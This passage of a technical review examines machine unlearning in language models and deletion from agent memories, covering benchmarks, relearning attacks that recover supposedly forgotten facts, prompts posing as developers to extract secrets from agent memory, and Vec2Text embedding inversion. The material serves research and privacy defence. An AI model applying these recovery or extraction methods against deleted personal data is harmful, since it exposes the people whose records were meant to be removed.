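TOFU avoids this problem by using fictitious authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 of them, each with 20 question-answer pairs, and fine-tuned language models on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the researchers could also fine-tune a reference model on only the others and be confident that it had no information about the ones to be forgotten.

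For each question about a forgotten author, TOFU computes a *truth ratio*, the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one. This helps detect a model that no longer gives the exact answer but still assigns the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. A statistical test then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the reference model. A *p*-value below 0.05 means that the test detects a difference between the two, so a high value is better.

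None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried, among them gradient ascent, gradient difference and the KL variant, passed the test on the smallest task. That task has only 40 questions, which gives the test little data, so failing it is fairly strong evidence against the methods. Some models passed on the larger tasks, but they had become unusable. Asked about a forgotten author's plans, one model began a sentence and then kept repeating "running". NPO was a real advance by this measure. Zhang and colleagues report that it gave reasonable results with half of the authors in the forget set, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

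TOFU has become the standard test, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed". Failing it is good evidence that a method does not work, but passing is weaker evidence that it does, because the test uses only the model's output probabilities, the operator receives a perfect list of what to forget, and each fact has exactly one known source. The original version also does not cover the reasoning that newer models write before they answer. *R-TOFU* (2025) adds this reasoning to the dataset, because a model could leave Maria's address out of its answer but still include it in its reasoning.

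*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text instead of invented profiles: BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It sets six criteria. The model shouldn't recite the deleted text or answer questions about it, and nobody should be able to tell that the model was trained on it. For the operator, the model should keep its abilities, and the method should handle large forget sets and successive deletion requests.

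The table shows the first four criteria for the news articles. Recitation, knowledge and retained knowledge measure overlap with the correct text. The privacy score comes from a test that estimates whether a model trained on a given text. A score of zero means the test does no better than on the retrained model. A large negative score means the model still shows signs of having trained on the deleted articles. A large positive score means it shows fewer such signs for them than for articles it never trained on, which also reveals that they were deleted.

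| Model | Recitation | Knowledge of deleted articles | Privacy score | Knowledge of retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the deleted articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
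| NPO with retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO with KL | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |

The retrained model scores well above zero on the deleted articles, presumably because some answers are guessable, so a score of zero indicates damage rather than perfect forgetting. Gradient ascent comes closest to passing the privacy test, but it does so by wrecking the model. After NPO with retain training, the model has almost entirely stopped reciting the articles, yet it still answers questions about them nearly as well as the original model. An operator who checked only for copied text would miss this remaining knowledge.

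When Lee and colleagues split a larger forget set into four requests and handled them one after another, the unlearned models' performance on retained material tended to fall with each request. A service with many users would get far more than four requests.

These results are from 2024, on models with 7 billion weights. In MUSE, as in TOFU, the model learned the material through fine-tuning shortly before the researchers tried to remove it, which is also a limitation, though it looked minor at the time.

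### Gone or hidden?

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a strict definition of removal, under which the weights after unlearning carry no information about the answer. If Maria's house number had been 15 instead of 14, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different. Formally, the mutual information *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) must be zero, where *θ* stands for the trained weights, *U*(*θ*) for the weights after unlearning, and *Y* for the answer.

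Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so they devised an attack that gives a rough indication. They collected facts that don't help predict one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they trained the unlearned model for a few passes on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. Since training on the 628 could not teach the model the other 157, correct answers beyond chance had to come from information still in the weights after unlearning.

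They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mostly on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, and limited each method so that it reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by at most 5 percent. After extra training, the unlearned models were at least 88 percent as accurate on three sets of facts from pretraining as the original model given the same training. Even when they strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained material dropped to 25 percent, extra training recovered most of the forgotten years.

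The toy model suggests why. If the version in which gradient ascent lowered Maria's probability to 12 percent is then trained on Ben's address until Ben's probability is back at 95 percent, the shared number *c* rises. This raises Maria's probability to 32 percent, although the new training data didn't include her.

The results were different for facts learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for random names and then unlearned them. RMU again mostly hid the information, but for the other two methods the recovery rate was below 35 percent. Guessing among the four answer options would give 25 percent accuracy, so this is close to what one would expect if the information were gone. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though they tested only one such dataset. If they are right, TOFU and MUSE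 overstate how well the methods work, and Maria's address might be removable if it came from a company's fine-tuning data but probably not if it came from a web page in the pretraining data.

A failed attack doesn't prove that the facts are gone either. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering some would not uncover the rest. The attack did recover facts in one hard case they built, a model that had learned birth years in the first half of its layers and hidden them using only the second half. The model's accuracy rose from 35 to 83 percent.

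Whether an attack recovers forgotten facts also depends on its training data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) unlearned 10 TOFU authors, then compared two sets of training questions for bringing back their names. One set asked for other facts about the same authors, such as birthplace, and the other asked for different authors' names with the same phrasing. By the paper's measure, the second set was about twice as similar in wording to the forgotten questions, and the paper attributes relearning to this similarity. An auditor checking whether Maria's address is gone should therefore train the model on other people's addresses as well as on other facts about Maria.

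Information can sometimes be recovered from a model without further training. Deeb and Roger cite an earlier audit of a model that had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter, in which changing the format of the questions brought information back. Their own experiments also changed the format, unlearning plain statements and testing with multiple-choice questions.

Operators often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it takes less memory. This rounding, called *quantisation*, can accidentally undo unlearning. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, rounding to the nearest tenth would turn both values into 0.3 and erase the change. Methods that try to protect other knowledge make small changes, so they are plausibly the most exposed. Xu and colleagues include quantisation among the recovery tests a removal claim should face, and they ask for a comparison with a reference model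 rounded the same way. They also want attackers to try to extract strings that the model never learned, because a strong enough attack can force a model to output nearly anything.

### What has improved since

Newer methods compromise better between forgetting and usefulness. ReGLU, for example, restricts the update by training a small set of added weights and steering them away from directions that the retain data uses. In results that Xu and colleagues review, gradient difference combined with ReGLU cut a model's accuracy on the biology and cyber questions of WMDP to 35.1 percent, against 38.1 percent for a competing design, while the model kept at least 95 percent of its score on a general knowledge test. An accuracy of 35.1 percent is still ten points above guessing. Low accuracy also doesn't show that the forgetting will withstand an attack, because accuracy after RMU was low too until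 Deeb and Roger attacked it.

Other methods target relearning directly. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into more interpretable features, to find the features for a concept and edit the weights behind them. In tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, its edits resisted relearning better than those of the methods it was compared with. It can edit only features that the autoencoder finds, and it doesn't change the model's attention weights. LAU alternates between searching for changes to the activations that bring the knowledge back and training the model to withstand them.

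Such claims call for some caution. RepNoise, an earlier method, was meant to make harmful knowledge hard to restore by fine-tuning, but Deeb and Roger tried many more training settings and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Xu and colleagues likewise warn against treating resistance to the attack used in training as protection against other attacks.

Rankings also depend on which measures are included, even on one benchmark with the same models. In OpenUnlearning, a matched comparison on TOFU, SimNPO (a simplified relative of NPO) scored higher than RMU on a combined measure of memorisation, privacy and usefulness, although RMU suppressed memorised answers more. Gradient difference did badly because of its privacy score, and leaving privacy out reversed the ranking in its favour.

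### Removing data and preventing outputs

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that the field conflates *removal*, which takes the influence of training data out of the weights, with *suppression*, which keeps certain content out of the model's outputs. They hold that neither guarantees the other. Even with better methods, an operator would still have to decide which goal to pursue.

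Deeb and Roger's results support half of this, since their models had stopped giving the answers while most of the information was still there. For the other half, Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number that is removed from the data. A model retrained from scratch may still produce the number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. The example proves less than it seems to, because a model that can generate any number can generate Maria's, but nobody reading the output would know that it was hers.

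Their stronger example is CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures include people's own photographs from places like Disney World. In MUSE, too, the retrained model could still answer some questions about articles it had never processed. In such cases the operator has to decide how much else to delete, and there may be no good stopping point. If the operator deletes only official pictures of Spiderman, photographs of Halloween costumes remain, but deleting everything red and blue with a spider on it would remove far more than anyone wanted.

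Suppression may often be all that people need. Bogen and colleagues write that in many cases it seems to be what the interested parties care about, and they cite a 2019 European ruling under which Google had to keep certain links out of search results but not necessarily delete the underlying data. Liu similarly distinguishes between taking back data that someone is entitled to withdraw and correcting a model's faults, where a method can be useful without any formal guarantee. Deeb and Roger also allow that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach.

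The reply seems right where the harm lies in the output and the operator controls every way of using the model. If a company runs the model on its own servers, doesn't let customers fine-tune it and checks what it produces, then information that only further training would reveal is fairly well protected. (Users can still bring removed information back by putting it in the prompt, which no change to the weights prevents.)

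The reply fails once the weights are public, because anyone can then download the model, leave out its output filters, and run the relearning attack. It also fails when someone objects to a fact being used rather than disclosed, as with the assistant that doesn't reveal Maria's address but uses it to choose plumbers. And if she doesn't want anyone to know that her records were in the training data, heavy suppression can reveal that they were. In the MUSE results, gradient difference and NPO with retain training made the deleted articles so abnormally unfamiliar to the model that the privacy test could identify them.

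Another drawback of a filter is that the operator may need to keep a copy of the address, as with an instruction to withhold it. For example, when Facebook tried to stop the spread of intimate images shared without consent, it asked the people affected to upload the pictures so that it would know what to remove.

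## When is deleting a piece of stored text as good as retraining?

Approximate unlearning is difficult because training spreads a fact over many weights. But if Maria's assistant learned her address only from a message, and the operator never trains a model on the assistant's conversations, the address isn't in the weights. Deleting the stored text can then match retraining exactly, if the rest of the system meets some conditions.

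### Why deletion can be exact

Write *θ* for a model's weights, *q* for the question and *c* for the rest of the context. The model gives an answer *y* with probability *p*(*y* | *θ*, *q*, *c*). The context can vary too, because the agent wrote its notes with some randomness, so the overall probability of an answer is

*p*(*y* | *q*) = sum over *c* of *p*(*c* | *q*) × *p*(*y* | *θ*, *q*, *c*).

Let *z* be the fact to forget, here Maria's address. The baseline is an assistant that never received *z* from any source. If the assistant after the deletion has the same weights as the baseline, the second factor is the same for both in every context. If each context also has the same probability for both, the first factor is the same too. Each answer then has the same probability from both assistants, so the deletion achieves exact unlearning without any training.

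This holds however large the model is, and nobody needs to understand how it works inside. It also covers questions that no tester thought of. For *z* to be gone, the system has to meet three conditions:

- The weights contain nothing about *z*. This applies to every model in the system, including the one that computes embeddings.
- No derived copy of *z* remains where it could affect a later context.
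- The agent has no outside route to *z*, such as a web search or another company's records.

Maria's message meets the condition on the weights because it arrived after training. A fact about a celebrity probably wouldn't. If the assistant copied the address into Maria's calendar, the calendar entry is a derived copy outside the assistant's memory, and the operator has to remove it too. If a public directory lists the address, the assistant can still look it up, even after an exact deletion of her message.

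Exactness also requires the remaining text to be what the system would have stored without *z*. In *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024) studied a simple case in which an operator puts a few solved examples into the context instead of fine-tuning the model. The weights need no unlearning, but the operator has to choose the examples again as if the deleted one had never been in the collection. This is easy with random selection, because the operator only has to draw a replacement if the deleted example was in the context.

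Some better selection methods sort the whole collection into clusters by embedding and pick the example nearest the centre of each cluster. Suppose a cluster has four examples, with embeddings 1, 4, 5 and 10. The average is 5, so the example at 5 goes into the context. Someone then asks the operator to delete the example at 10, which the model never received. The average of the other three is 3.3, so the nearest example is now the one at 4. An operator who only deleted the example at 10 would wrongly keep using the one at 5.

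Muresanu and colleagues' method, ERASE, rounds the cluster centres so that they rarely move. If the operator rounds to the nearest multiple of 5, both averages become 5 and the choice doesn't change. One deletion from a large collection seldom changes the choice, and the expected computation per deletion doesn't grow with the size of the collection. However, the examples make every prompt longer. On one set of questions about sports, ERASE with two examples took less computation than fine-tuning only if fewer than about 5,200 questions arrived per deletion request.

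### A playbook with five entries

Unlike solved examples, an agent's notes build on one another. Suppose a packaging supplier uses an ACE-style agent to prepare quotes, and a customer, Harrow Foods, mentions in confidence that it will close its Leeds factory in March. The table shows the agent's playbook a few weeks later, what remains if code deletes entry 1, and what it would probably contain if Harrow had never mentioned the closure.

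| Playbook | After deleting entry 1 | If Harrow had never mentioned the closure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harrow will close its Leeds factory in March (confidential). | Gone | No such entry |
| 2. Don't offer Harrow contracts longer than three months for Leeds. | Unchanged | No such entry |
| 3. Confirm Leeds delivery dates with the site manager; no deliveries after February. | Unchanged | Confirm Leeds delivery dates with the site manager. |
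| 4. Check the stock list before promising a date. | Unchanged | Same |
| 5. Quote prices to Harrow without tax. | Unchanged | Same text, perhaps a lower "helpful" count |
| (No entry) | No entry | Offer Leeds the discount for 12-month contracts. |

Entry 2 is a lesson the agent drew from the secret. It doesn't mention the closure, but the agent will keep acting on it, and anyone who reads it may wonder what is wrong with Leeds.

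De-duplication produced entry 3 by merging two notes. The first recorded a lesson the agent had learned from a missed delivery, which was to check with the site manager. The second recorded the closure again, this time as an end date for deliveries. If the operator keeps entry 3, the date leaks, but deleting it also removes the lesson, which had nothing to do with the secret. The right repair is to restore the older wording, which is possible only if somebody kept it.

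The last row is an entry the agent never wrote because entry 2 made it pointless, so no deletion can produce it. The operator could remove the secret from the playbook by deleting entries 1 and 2 and editing entry 3, but the result still wouldn't be the playbook that would have existed without the secret. That difference hardly matters to Harrow. It matters more to the supplier, whose agent may keep missing a sale, and to anyone who wants to call the deletion exact.

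ACE would not help the operator much with this. Zhang and colleagues describe an identifier and counters for each entry, but no record of the message or task it came from. Code can delete entry 1 by its identifier, but nothing in the playbook connects entry 1 with entries 2 and 3. Somebody who knows about the closure would probably spot those two in a playbook of five entries, but might well miss them if there were five hundred.

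A more reliable method is to rebuild the playbook from a version saved before Harrow's message. The operator repeats the later jobs without the message, much as SISA goes back to a checkpoint. This is retraining in a sense, but it changes only text. In the ACE experiments, writing a playbook for AppWorld took about 2 hours and 40 minutes, and a full run on the financial labelling task cost $2.90, compared with the roughly $74,000 for training a small language model.

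To rebuild the playbook, the operator has to keep records of all the earlier jobs, which are more confidential material to protect. Some jobs involve conversations that nobody can repeat. The new playbook may also be noticeably better or worse than the old one, given how much Pham and colleagues' results varied with the order of the tasks. Still, exact forgetting is practical for an agent whose tasks can be run again, but not for a language model's weights.

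### Models built to keep facts outside the weights

The condition on the weights is much harder to meet for facts that were public before training. A few research groups have designed models to address this.

Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, did it by restricting the training data. They trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on public-domain text and openly licensed software, and put riskier text, such as copyrighted books, into a separate datastore that the model uses only when it runs. The better of their two retrieval methods makes an entry for every token in a book, consisting of an embedding of the words before it and the token itself. While the model writes, the system finds the entries whose embeddings are closest to the current text and mixes their tokens into the prediction:

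*p*(next token) = *λ* × *p*(from the model) + (1 − *λ*) × *p*(from the datastore),

where *λ* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Each entry depends only on its own book. If an operator removes a book, the remaining entries are therefore the ones that would have existed if nobody had added it, which isn't true of the playbook.

To test removal, Min and colleagues measured a model's *perplexity* on each of the seven Harry Potter books. Lower perplexity means the model predicts a text better. The average was 12.9 with the other six books in the datastore and 16.5 with no Harry Potter books in it, close to the 17.4 the model scored without a datastore. Removing the books undid about four-fifths of the datastore's benefit, and the rest presumably came from other books.

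The design made the model somewhat worse. Across eight kinds of text that its training data covered poorly, SILO with the datastore had an average perplexity of 12.0 (lower is better), compared with 11.3 for Pythia, a similar-sized model trained mostly on restricted text. The datastore also made SILO considerably slower. The other retrieval method, which pastes retrieved text into the context as agent memories do, only lowered perplexity from 19.0 for the model alone to 16.9. Current models use their contexts far better than a small model from 2023, so the gap between the two retrieval methods has probably narrowed.

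In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents but not on the specific facts in them. They later renamed their design Limited Memory Language Models (LMLMs). A helper model marks facts in the training text, such as Napoleon's date of birth. It copies each one to a database as an entity, a relation and a value, and inserts a lookup command into the text just before the value. The training loss skips the value itself, so training teaches the model to look the date up and does little to make it memorise the date. When the finished model writes a lookup command, ordinary code finds the closest match in the database and puts its value into the context.

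To make an LMLM forget 5 percent of TOFU's invented authors, Zhao and colleagues just deleted their entries from its database. The model then passed TOFU's statistical test and lost no general ability, whereas a model treated with NPO lost some. The design also improved factual accuracy. In short biographies, 31.9 percent of the claims made by an LMLM with 382 million weights were correct, compared with 14.0 percent for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. The two models scored about the same on general language tests. However, the lookup commands make the model more expensive to train and run, and the database covers only facts that fit the entity-relation-value form.

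Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge stays in the weights. With the database switched off, the model still completed 38.5 percent of a set of factual statements correctly, compared with 58.1 percent with it on, though many of the statements are easy to guess, such as those about a person's occupation.

In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) deleted facts together with every alias they had listed, then asked about each fact with lookups off and again with lookups on. Over 12,228 pairs of tests, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11 percent of the time with lookups off. With lookups on, it did so 0.7 percent of the time using the database that Zhao and colleagues had released, and 13.6 percent using small databases that Raeesi and Roed had filled with near-paraphrases. The 13.6 percent is worse than it looks, because the model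 had answered only about 33 percent of those questions correctly before the deletion.

In one case, deleting the entry for Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States did not change the model's answer, because the search found another entry that gave the city as the seat of government of "Government of United States". The model would have given the same answer if the database had never contained the deleted entry, so the deletion may have been exact even though the fact remained. The system was also set to use the closest entry when none was similar enough to the query, which may have made things worse.

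The 0.11 percent is a very good result, but it comes from one small model that was tested only by asking it questions. Extra training would be a stricter test of what is in the weights, since it recovered much of the removed information in Deeb and Roger's experiments.

A newer version removes the restriction on the form of the facts. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, store free-form snippets of text, and the model searches for them with its activations instead of a written command. Deletion again passed the TOFU test without loss of ability. With only 360 million weights, the model scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of difficult factual questions, which is about level with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the database off, it scored 0.5. (The test is meant to measure what models have memorised, so being able to look things up is a large advantage.)

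That was the largest model Feldman and colleagues trained, and they leave open how to update the database's search index after someone fine-tunes the model. Agents today run on far larger models trained in the ordinary way. Their operators can assume the weights don't contain what a customer told the agent last week, but they can't assume the same about text that was on the web before training.

### What readability adds

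Deletion is exact when the entries are separate from the weights and don't depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues base their claim on people being able to read the context, but exact deletion doesn't require that. Code needs only an entry's identifier to delete it, so it could delete an encrypted entry just as well. Nobody can read the embeddings in SILO's datastore, yet it is easier to remove a book from it cleanly than to remove Harrow's secret from the playbook.

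Readable text helps a person or a model find the entries to delete. Maria will ask the operator to forget where she lives without giving entry numbers, so someone or something has to work out which entries she means.

Someone also has to decide how much the request covers. Liu asks whether unlearning Joe Biden also means unlearning the colour of his cat, and entry 2 of the playbook raises a similar question. Because the text is readable, an editor can cut "no deliveries after February" from entry 3 and keep the rest. Harrow's lawyer could then read the playbook and confirm that it no longer mentions the closure.

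This works for a playbook, but nobody can read through the 54.6 million entries in the LMLM database. Raeesi and Roed suggest that a deletion should also remove every entry whose embedding is close to the deleted one. That would catch many paraphrases, but it would probably remove harmless entries too. They also suggest storing each fact once and making every alternative wording a pointer to it, so that one deletion covers them all. This seems to me the better design if the operator can plan ahead.

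### Facts that the remaining entries imply

Even a careful reader can miss what several entries reveal together. Suppose Maria's town has 10,000 homes and the operator deletes her address. One remaining entry records that she lives north of the river, where there are 2,000 homes. Another gives her children's school, which serves 200 of those, and a third gives her bus stop, which narrows the 200 to 10. None of the three entries looks like an address.

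Language models are good at this kind of inference. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) tested them on real Reddit profiles and found that they could infer personal attributes such as location, income and sex with up to 85 percent accuracy. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the test used 520 profiles labelled by hand with eight attributes, and GPT-4 did best. The models worked 240 times as fast as people, at about a hundredth of the cost. Anonymising the text didn't protect the users effectively. Models have improved much since 2023, so an operator should assume that current ones infer more.

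An agent's lessons can also reveal sensitive information. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) cites one study in which researchers extracted private information from agent memory just by querying the agent, and another on how learned skills retain sensitive information from earlier interactions. Entry 2 of the playbook would be an example of a lesson that retains such information.

Such an inference means that the deletion failed only if some of the clues came from the deleted address. If Maria mentioned the school and the bus stop in other messages, an assistant that had never received her address could work it out just as well. But if the assistant wrote the entry about the river because it had her address, that entry is a derived copy and should have been deleted too.

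The 2023 memorisation overview *SoK* (not the 2026 review with the same short title) describes a test for trained models that can separate the two cases. As in the FlexOlmo extraction test, the tester compares the model with one that never trained on the record. If the attack works only on the model that trained on the record, that model had memorised the attribute. The same test should work for an agent if the tester compares its memory with one rebuilt without Maria's message.

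### Stored forms that nobody can read

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced Vec2Text, an attack that turns embeddings back into text, even though a person looking at an entry's embedding can't tell that it represents an address.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), which tried to reproduce the results, describes the attack. The attacker uses a model trained for the purpose to make a rough guess at the text, then computes the guess's embedding. A correction model receives the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a better guess. The attacker repeats the correction until the two embeddings nearly match.

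*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) notes that, in the strongest setting, Vec2Text recovered 92 percent of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings. "Maria lives at 14 Alder Street" is well under 32 tokens. The attacker needs access to the same embedding model and a lot of example text, but this isn't much of an obstacle, since Vec2Text worked on a commercial OpenAI model, and embedding five million short documents with that model cost about $35 at 2023 prices. The success rate varies with the data and settings, so the rate for a particular memory system may differ. Adding noise to the embeddings can make reconstruction harder, but once someone has asked for deletion, it is simpler to delete the embedding along with the entry.

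If the operator deletes a stored address but forgets to delete its embedding, the assistant's answers may not reveal the mistake. The embedding only helps the search find the entry, so once the entry is gone, the assistant could behave exactly as if it had never received the address. But anyone who copied the database could reconstruct the address from the embedding. Any argument that deletion is exactly as good as retraining therefore has to cover everything the system stores, as well as its answers.

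*Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (2022) formally defines a deletion as complete, roughly, if someone who has only what everyone except the person whose data is deleted exchanged with the operator could construct a state indistinguishable from the operator's real one. A deletion that left behind an embedding of Maria's address would normally fail this test, because nobody could construct the embedding without the address.

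The definition assumes that the operator is honest, since an operator can always keep a hidden copy on an ordinary computer. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) makes the same assumption in its definition and observes that in most cases a company seems to have nothing to gain from fulfilling a deletion request.

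## What else must go when a record is deleted, and can it be traced?

Of the three conditions for exact deletion, the one about derived copies depends most on how the operator builds the memory. An operator can't change what a pretrained model knows, but can decide which texts the agent sees when it writes a new text, and whether to record which ones it saw. In several studies from 2026, researchers planted secrets in agents' memories to see what survived deletion, and in a few they built systems that track the copies.

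### Secrets that survive in summaries

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, took chat histories that span several sessions and inserted invented secrets into each, such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829". The agent's memory then stored either the user's messages, the key facts that a model extracted from them, or a one-sentence summary of each session.

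Researchers deleted a secret token from an agent's memory in one of several ways, then tried to get the agent to reveal it. They asked for it directly, asked what the agent remembered about the user, and posed as developers who wanted to see the memory's contents. The token had more than five billion possible values, so an agent that gave the right one must have had it in memory.

The table shows the results for the model Gemma 3 12B when the memory held extracted facts as well as the original messages.

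| Deletion mode | What it does | Secret still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves everything in place | 21% |
| Raw text only | Removes the secret from the messages, but keeps their old embeddings and the extracted facts | 21% |
| Raw text, then new summaries | Also computes new embeddings and extracts the facts again from the cleaned messages | 0% |
| Full purge | Removes the secret from messages and facts, and drops any entry left empty | 0% |
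| Redaction | Replaces the secret with "[REDACTED]" everywhere | 0% |

Once facts had been extracted, deleting only the raw text was no better than doing nothing. The figure was similar for GPT-4o-mini (22 percent) and for Gemma with one-sentence summaries (19 percent). Every mode that also treated the extracted facts or summaries reduced the figure to zero.

The 20 percent reflects the model that wrote the summaries more than it reflects deletion. When the memory held only the original messages, the secret was recoverable in 79 percent of cases before any deletion, so the summarising step had already dropped most of the tokens, perhaps because they looked unimportant. Other models and other secrets give very different rates. In *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B copied 60 of 71 planted secrets exactly into a summary or an extracted fact. Most of those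 secrets were much like a door code that a user might tell an assistant. An address would probably survive summarising more often than a meaningless token, since assistants are supposed to remember things like addresses.

The zeros in the table also show only that the agent did not repeat the deleted string exactly. The deletion procedures were given that exact string to remove. If Maria's assistant had noted that she lives "on the street behind the old brewery", the procedures would not have removed the note, and the test would not have counted it as a leak. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real requests mostly concern facts that a model can paraphrase. Their deletion test covered only 50 conversations, and they did not look for secrets in embeddings or caches.

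Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, used secret codes made up of a region, a word and a number. In one experiment, the memory held the three parts in separate entries, along with a public rule for combining them. The complete code appeared nowhere, so a search for the exact string would miss it. Three models still gave the full code in 62 to 99 percent of cases. When the researchers removed the number, no model could give the full code, but the models usually still revealed the region and the word.

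Each agent had a twin for comparison, identical except that it had never received the secret. The twins never produced the secret, so the leaks must have come from the original message.

Saleh and colleagues also found a scoring problem. With one answer format, two of the models had an official leak rate of zero, although the secret appeared in about three quarters of their replies. The models had put it in a field that the scoring program didn't check. An operator should therefore search the full replies before reporting zero leakage.

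### Following a message from context to context

Searching for the deleted text can miss paraphrases, so an operator can instead record where each text came from. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) uses a *provenance graph* for this, with a node for each message and an arrow from every message in a reply's context to that reply.

Ohrimenko says that a message *taints* a reply if it was in the reply's context, or if it taints something else that was. The *dependence set* Dep(*m*) contains the message *m* and everything it taints:

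Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m*′) for every reply *m*′ that had *m* in its context.

Deleting *m* means removing all of Dep(*m*) and keeping everything else. Her example is a conversation of eight messages. The user writes the odd-numbered ones and the assistant replies in the even-numbered ones. In message 1 the user mentions living in Paris, and in message 2 the assistant confirms it. The graph records these contexts:

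| Reply | Messages in its context | Tainted by message 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1, 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | No |
| 8 | 1, 7 | Yes |

Following the arrows from message 1 leads to replies 2, 4 and 8, so deleting message 1 removes those three too. A search for "Paris" would find only messages 1 and 2, but anyone could still work out the city from replies 4 and 8. Reply 6 stays because the assistant wrote it without seeing any of these messages.

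A reply can also carry a fact from a message that was never in its context. Suppose the assistant always gets the last five messages. Reply 8 then has messages 3 to 7 in its context, but not message 1. The assistant wrote reply 4 with message 1 in its context, so reply 4 may repeat the city, and reply 8 can pick it up from there. A fact can pass from reply to reply in this way for as long as the conversation goes on, even after the original message has dropped out of the context.

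The same mechanism makes it very hard to delete a fact from a general summary without losing much else. Suppose Maria's assistant updates her profile after every conversation and includes it in every later context. She mentions her address in the third of fifty conversations. The profile is tainted from then on, and so is every reply in the remaining forty-seven conversations, even those unrelated to her address. Each new version of the profile draws on those conversations, so it is tainted too. The strict rule would require the operator to delete nearly everything because of one message. Always including the previous exchange has a similar effect, because it links every reply to the one before.

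ACE is an extreme case because it puts its whole playbook into the context before each task. In the packaging supplier's playbook, every entry the agent wrote after the one about the Leeds factory therefore counts as tainted, even the advice to check the stock list.

Taint means only that one text could have influenced another. Most of those forty-seven conversations probably have nothing to do with Maria's address. Ohrimenko suggests looser rules for less sensitive cases, such as removing only the replies that had the message directly in their context, or estimating which messages actually influenced a reply.

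Ameur and colleagues tried an estimate of this kind, recording as sources only the three items in the context whose embeddings were closest to the new text. With Qwen2.5-7B writing session summaries, deletion then left the topic of 13 of the 71 secrets readable in some summary or fact. When they recorded everything in the context, deletion left none readable. They also prove that if the record includes everything the writing model received, text outside the dependence set can't carry information about the deleted message, because that text depends only on other inputs, the weights and chance.

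The proof assumes that the inputs are independent of one another, but people's messages often aren't. The graph has no arrows into the user's messages because the system doesn't know what the user had in mind when writing them. Ohrimenko gives the example of a user who says "I live in Paris" and later mentions running along the Seine. The second message isn't in the dependence set of the first, so it stays when the first is deleted, even though it hints at the city.

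### How well does tracing work in practice?

Ohrimenko built a system called DeLLM around the graph. For each question, it searches the stored messages and puts at most five of the most similar ones into the context, which keeps the dependence sets small. The system then adds the reply and its sources to the graph. When the user asks for a deletion, ordinary code finds the matching messages, follows the arrows and removes everything it reaches.

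In the main test, 100 invented people each told the assistant ten facts about themselves, then asked it to forget one. The comparison system kept the whole conversation in its context and was instructed to remove things on request. The table shows how often each system, using gpt-4.1-nano, correctly answered questions about the facts after the request.

| System | Deleted facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
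| Whole conversation in context | 96% | 99.7% |
| DeLLM | 2.5% | 100% |
| No memory at all | 1% | – |

DeLLM did nearly as well at forgetting as a model with no memory, and it kept the other facts. But the comparison system is easy to beat, because it removes nothing from its context and only instructs the model to act as if the fact were gone. With this kind of memory, gpt-5-nano's accuracy on facts about TOFU's invented authors rose from 89 percent before the request to forget to 95 percent after it. Ohrimenko attributes this to the request repeating the fact, which puts it closer to the question.

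A more serious alternative, deletion by similarity, removes every message whose embedding is close enough to the deleted one. This resembles what Raeesi and Roed suggested for fact databases. Ohrimenko tested deletion by similarity on 20 of the invented people with different similarity thresholds. At a threshold of 0.2 (where 1 is a perfect match), the model still answered 9 percent of the questions about deleted facts, and its accuracy on facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100 to 86 percent. To forget as thoroughly as DeLLM, the system needed a threshold of 0.1, which lowered that accuracy to 25.8 percent.

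Choosing a threshold in advance is also hard. At 0.4, the model could still answer about half of the questions about deleted facts in this test, but only 18 percent in a test with longer conversations between two people.

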